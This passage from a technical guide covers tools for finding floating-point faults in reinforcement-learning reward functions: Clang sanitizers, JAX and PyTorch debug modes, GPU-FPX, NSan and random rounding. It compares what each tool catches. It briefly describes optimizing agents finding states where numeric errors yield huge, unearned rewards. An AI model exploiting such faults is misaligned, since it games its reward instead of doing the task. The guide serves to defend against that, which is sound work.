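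Setting NumPy to raise an error instead of a warning adds little computing time, because NumPy already reads the processor's floating-point flags after its operations. The setting doesn't cover PyTorch, JAX, simulators written in C or plain Python numbers. In plain Python, for example, 1e200 * 1e200 silently gives infinity.

### Compiler checks

Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, can add checks for undefined behaviour, which is any operation for which the language standard sets no rules. Two of these checks concern floating-point numbers, but the general option `-fsanitize=undefined` turns on only one of them.

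| Check | What it reports | Part of `-fsanitize=undefined` in Clang? |
|---|---|---|
| `float-divide-by-zero` | A floating-point divisor of exactly zero | No |
| `float-cast-overflow` | A floating-point value too large for an integer type | Yes |

LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* explains the difference. The C and C++ standards leave floating-point division by zero undefined, but Clang follows IEEE 754 and returns infinity or NaN, so the general option leaves this check out. The list of default checks that MaskRay, in *All about UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, printed from the compiler agrees. GCC, the other common compiler, leaves out both. With Clang, this command turns on everything a reward function needs:

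```
clang++ -g -fsanitize=undefined,float-divide-by-zero reward_test.cpp
```

Clang's `float-cast-overflow` check covers only conversions to integers. It doesn't report a reward that overflows during conversion from binary32 to binary16, because Clang counts infinity as part of the range of every floating-point format. An overflow during conversion to an integer may explain the zero force in Feldt's aircraft-braking simulation, and this check would have reported that overflow.

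By default, the program prints a report and continues. The option `-fno-sanitize-recover=float-divide-by-zero` makes it exit instead. LLVM describes the runtime overhead as small but gives no figure. It expects no false positives. Neither check detects an overflow in ordinary arithmetic, the square root of a negative number, or division by a tiny number such as 10⁻³⁰.

### JAX and PyTorch debugging modes

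JAX can look for NaN after this setting:

```python
jax.config.update("jax_debug_nans", True)
```

JAX then checks the output of each compiled function. If it finds a NaN, it reruns the function one operation at a time to locate the source, and raises an error. But if a comparison inside the function has already turned the NaN into an ordinary reward, the output contains no NaN and JAX raises no error. A separate setting, `jax_debug_infs`, checks for infinity.

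JAX's checkify adds the checks to the function itself, so it can detect a NaN that never reaches the output:

```python
checks = checkify.float_checks | checkify.user_checks
checked = jax.jit(checkify.checkify(reward, errors=checks))
err, r = checked(state)
err.throw()
```

The float checks cover NaN and division by zero, but not overflow. The user checks are conditions the programmer writes into the function, such as `checkify.check(r <= 10000, "reward too large")`. The function returns any error as a value, so a program that leaves out the last line ignores the error. Both JAX methods slow the program down, and how much depends on how often it calls small functions.

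PyTorch's anomaly detection watches the backward pass, in which PyTorch computes gradients:

```python
torch.autograd.set_detect_anomaly(True)
```

PyTorch's anomaly detection raises an error when a step of the backward pass produces NaN, and shows the line of the forward calculation that corresponds to that step. Suppose a program differentiates √(dx² + dy²) at a distance of zero. The square root is correctly computed as 0, but its derivative is infinite. The next backward step multiplies this infinity by the derivative of dx², which is 0, and gets NaN. The error therefore points to the line that squares dx, although the square root caused the problem.

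Most reward functions aren't part of the backward pass, because the learner treats the reward as a fixed number. A NaN reward therefore triggers the error only once it reaches the loss, and the message then points to a line in the training code. A reward of 1,000,000 usually triggers nothing. The mode also slows training noticeably, so it's best kept for tracing a NaN that other checks have already found.

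### Tracing a NaN to its source

*FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages for a NaN or infinity. One operation generates it, others propagate it, and a comparison or similar operation may "kill" it by returning an ordinary value. FloatTracker, part of the paper's toolkit for the programming language Julia, logs all three kinds of event with the line of code. The log of kills is especially useful for reward code because it shows where a NaN may have become a valid score.

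They tried it on a simulation of shallow water. Raising a setting that roughly controls the time step size from 0.9 to 1.6 filled parts of the result with NaN. The log showed that one NaN came from subtracting −∞ from −∞, and that an infinity came from squaring about −1.5 × 10³¹ in binary32. So an earlier overflow led to the NaN.

FloatTracker can also insert NaN at random operations to test how a program handles it. In one library for differential equations, the program detected the NaN, printed that it would exit, and then entered an infinite loop that would end only if a comparison with NaN became true.

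Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* that GPUs have no exception flags. GPU programs therefore need separate tools. FPChecker adds its checks during compilation, so it needs the source code. GPU-FPX, from the same toolkit as FloatTracker, adds them to the compiled program, so it also covers libraries that come without source.

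Allred and colleagues ran GPU-FPX on a short fluid simulation with 21 GPU programs. The tool detected three NaNs, one infinity and two divisions by zero. They don't report how much the tool slowed the simulation or whether any of the six exceptions affected the result.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues studied 397 numerical bugs from GitHub, and NaN, infinity and other special values accounted for only 12.1 percent of them. In 45.1 percent of cases, the program produced a wrong result rather than an error message. The sample contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so the true share of silent faults may be higher. The researchers recommend comparing GPU results with those from a CPU version of the same program, which can reveal wrong finite values that GPU-FPX does not detect.

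### Shadow values with NSan

NSan is a numerical sanitizer that looks for lost precision. Courbet (2021), in *NSan*, describes how the compiler adds a second, more precise calculation to the program:

1. Every binary32 number gets a shadow value in binary64, and every binary64 number gets one in a 128-bit format.
2. Each operation runs twice, once on the program's values and once on the shadows. For a library function such as the binary32 cosine, NSan uses the more precise version for the shadow.
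3. The shadows follow the values through memory and function calls. If a number comes from code compiled without NSan, a new shadow starts from that number.
4. NSan compares a value with its shadow when the value leaves a function as an argument, a return value or a store to memory. It also repeats every comparison with the shadows and warns if the answer changes, which catches the unstable tests that Fluctuat looks for.
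5. Two thresholds decide whether the difference matters. LLVM's *nsan_flags.inc* sets the absolute one to 2⁻³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the relative one to 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.0002 percent. NSan warns only if the difference exceeds both.

The one-pass variance of the rewards 1000.00 and 1000.02 is 0 when the program computes it in binary32, but about 0.0001 in NSan's binary64 shadow calculation. NSan warns when the variance function returns, before the program divides by 0 + 10⁻⁸ and turns an ordinary reward into 1,000,000. Traps and NaN checks would miss this error because every value in the calculation is finite.

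A warning doesn't always mean a serious fault. The progress reward from the section on Fluctuat can be off by 0.4 percent at a speed of 1 metre per second. That is far above the relative threshold, so NSan would warn at many steps even though the error is harmless.

#### Test results and cost

Courbet compared NSan with other tools on a long sum. Simple addition in binary32 had a relative error of 0.0036 percent, and NSan gave one warning. NSan gave no warnings for Kahan's method, which tracks the digits lost at each step. FpDebug, an older tool that uses shadow values, reported about a million discrepancies for each method because it checks every intermediate result.

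The next table shows how long Kahan's method takes with a million numbers. Verificarlo and Verrou change the rounding at random, and a user normally needs to run either one many times.

| Tool | Milliseconds per run | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1 |
| NSan, binary32 program | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| NSan, binary64 program | 56.7 | 17.2 |
| Verrou, random rounding | 117.0 | 35.4 |
| Verificarlo, random changes | 132.3 | 40.0 |
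| FpDebug | 1,573.3 | 476.6 |

Complete programs slowed down more. In the standard SPECfp2006 test suite, a physics simulation called milc went from 3.73 to 505.4 seconds, a factor of about 135. Five other programs slowed down by factors of about 30 to 72, and one ran too briefly to measure well. Most of the time went into computing shadows, because ordinary processors need software to calculate in the 128-bit format. NSan also uses four times as much memory as the original program. A full physics simulator would often be too slow with NSan, but a reward function would not.

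NSan flagged between 0 and 1,182 instructions in each of the same programs. One correct warning in the graphics program povray involved a division by a small value. Some warnings were false alarms, for example where later code replaced an inaccurate small number with a fixed minimum.

#### Running NSan and reading its silence

LLVM merged the compiler part of NSan in June 2024, and the source code of version 19.1.7 includes its runtime library. The sanitizer works on Linux and needs C or C++ code, so the C translation written for a sound analyzer is a good starting point:

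```
clang++ -g -fsanitize=numerical reward_test.cpp -o reward_test
NSAN_OPTIONS=check_nan=true,halt_on_error=0 ./reward_test
```

By default, NSan stops at the first warning, and the second option makes it continue. Calling `__nsan_check_float(d)` adds a check at a chosen point, such as just before a division by `d`.

A developer wrote in *[RFC] Revival of numerical sanitizer*, the proposal to add the tool to LLVM, that the sanitizer can help find the source of NaNs. But a NaN passes the comparison with its shadow unless the `check_nan` option is on, and that option was still off by default in May 2026. LLVM's automatic test *nan.cpp* turns the option on to catch a function that returns a NaN from p/q.

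Infinity appears to pass even with the option on. In the comparison code of LLVM's *nsan.cpp*, the difference between two infinities is NaN, which passes the test by design. If only the program's value is infinite, as with 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ in binary32, the code checks whether ∞ × 2¹⁹ is at most ∞, which is true, so it should give no warning. A two-line program can confirm this for an installed version, and a separate check for finite values catches the infinities.

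The relative threshold is the same for binary32 and binary64. It allows an error of about 16 to 32 ulps in a binary32 value but billions of ulps in a binary64 value, so a binary64 result can lose more than half of its digits without a warning.

The shadow can also be wrong in the same way as the program. After 100 steps of the short loop that Goubault and Putot analysed, the program and the shadow both hold 100 instead of 6. If the function keeps its intermediate values in registers and returns only the last one, NSan reports no error, although Fluctuat finds it.

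### Random rounding

Another way to measure lost precision is to run the same calculation several times, randomly rounding the result of each operation up or down. Only the digits that stay the same across runs are likely to be reliable.

In the variance example, the true variance is 0.0001, but random rounding gives −0.0625, 0 or 0.0625, depending on the run. The results don't agree on a single digit or even on the sign, so a reviewer would know not to divide by them.

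CADNA repeats each operation within one run and needs changes to the source code, which Courbet considers impractical for large programs. Verrou works on the finished program:

```
valgrind --tool=verrou --rounding-mode=random ./reward_test
```

If each run takes 35 times as long as the original program, ten runs take about 350 times as long. Verrou runs on a framework called Valgrind, which runs only one thread at a time, so a parallel simulation slows down further. Verrou doesn't recognise functions such as cosine, and changing the rounding inside them can cause false alarms.

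Comparing only final results has the same weakness as NSan in the loop above, because every run ends at 100. Random rounding does have one advantage over a shadow value, because it estimates the number of correct digits instead of giving a warning at a fixed threshold.

### One reward under every tool

Suppose the reward is 1/d in binary32, where d is the distance to a target, and the designer decides that no reward should exceed 10,000. A reviewer first calls the function on 1,000 random distances between 0 and 1 metre. There is about a 90 percent chance that none is below 0.0001, in which case none of the tools, including the reward limit, reports a fault.

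The reviewer then chooses values that an optimizer might find. The table's last column shows the variance example, in which cancellation produces a finite reward of 1,000,000.

| Check | d = 10⁻⁶ | d = 10⁻⁴⁰ | d = 0 | d = NaN | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finite check on the reward | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware traps or NumPy errors | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
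| Clang, `float-divide-by-zero` | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| `jax_debug_nans` | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| checkify, float checks | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPU-FPX | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NSan, default settings | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| NSan with `check_nan` | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

(A distance of 10⁻⁴⁰ makes 1/d overflow. Processors that replace such tiny numbers with zero treat it like d = 0.)

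Only the reward limit catches the fault in the first column. The division is accurate and its result is an ordinary number. NSan reports nothing because its shadow calculation of 1/10⁻⁶ also gives 1,000,000. The fault is in the formula, and a program can detect it only if someone has stated what the reward should be.

The limit also catches the problem much earlier. If an optimizer starts at d = 1 and halves the distance at each improvement, the reward passes 10,000 at the 14th halving. It overflows to infinity at the 128th, when a finite check or an overflow trap would detect it, and d becomes exactly zero at the 150th. Before the overflow, the agent would have received more than 100 rewards that were finite but far too large.

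### Choosing the inputs

A clean run is evidence only about inputs like the ones the program received. If 1,000 independent random states produce no report, the reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such states trigger the fault, but this bound does not apply to the states an optimizer will choose.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues built GPU-NBDetect, which generates difficult inputs by changing floating-point values according to seven rules and checks the results for six kinds of bug. It reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions from four GPU libraries, and developers had confirmed 60 of the bugs. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes a tool that repeatedly changes a GPU program's inputs to reach new parts of the code, and says that GPU-FPX can easily run inside this testing loop. GPU-FPX would then check for NaN and infinity as the program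 ran on the generated inputs.

A simple search can do something similar for a reward function. With the checks switched on, the reviewer runs a small optimizer that tries to minimize the absolute value of each denominator or maximize each reward term. The search has to keep the state within the ranges that the environment permits, so that the agent could reach every reported fault.

The most relevant inputs come from training. The program can keep the low-overhead checks on throughout and save the states with the highest rewards, then replay them through a version of the reward function compiled with NSan. If the function normally takes one microsecond and NSan slows it down 17-fold, replaying a million states takes about 17 seconds. The saved states must include everything the function reads, in the original number format, because rounding a distance when saving it can prevent the fault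 from recurring in the replay.
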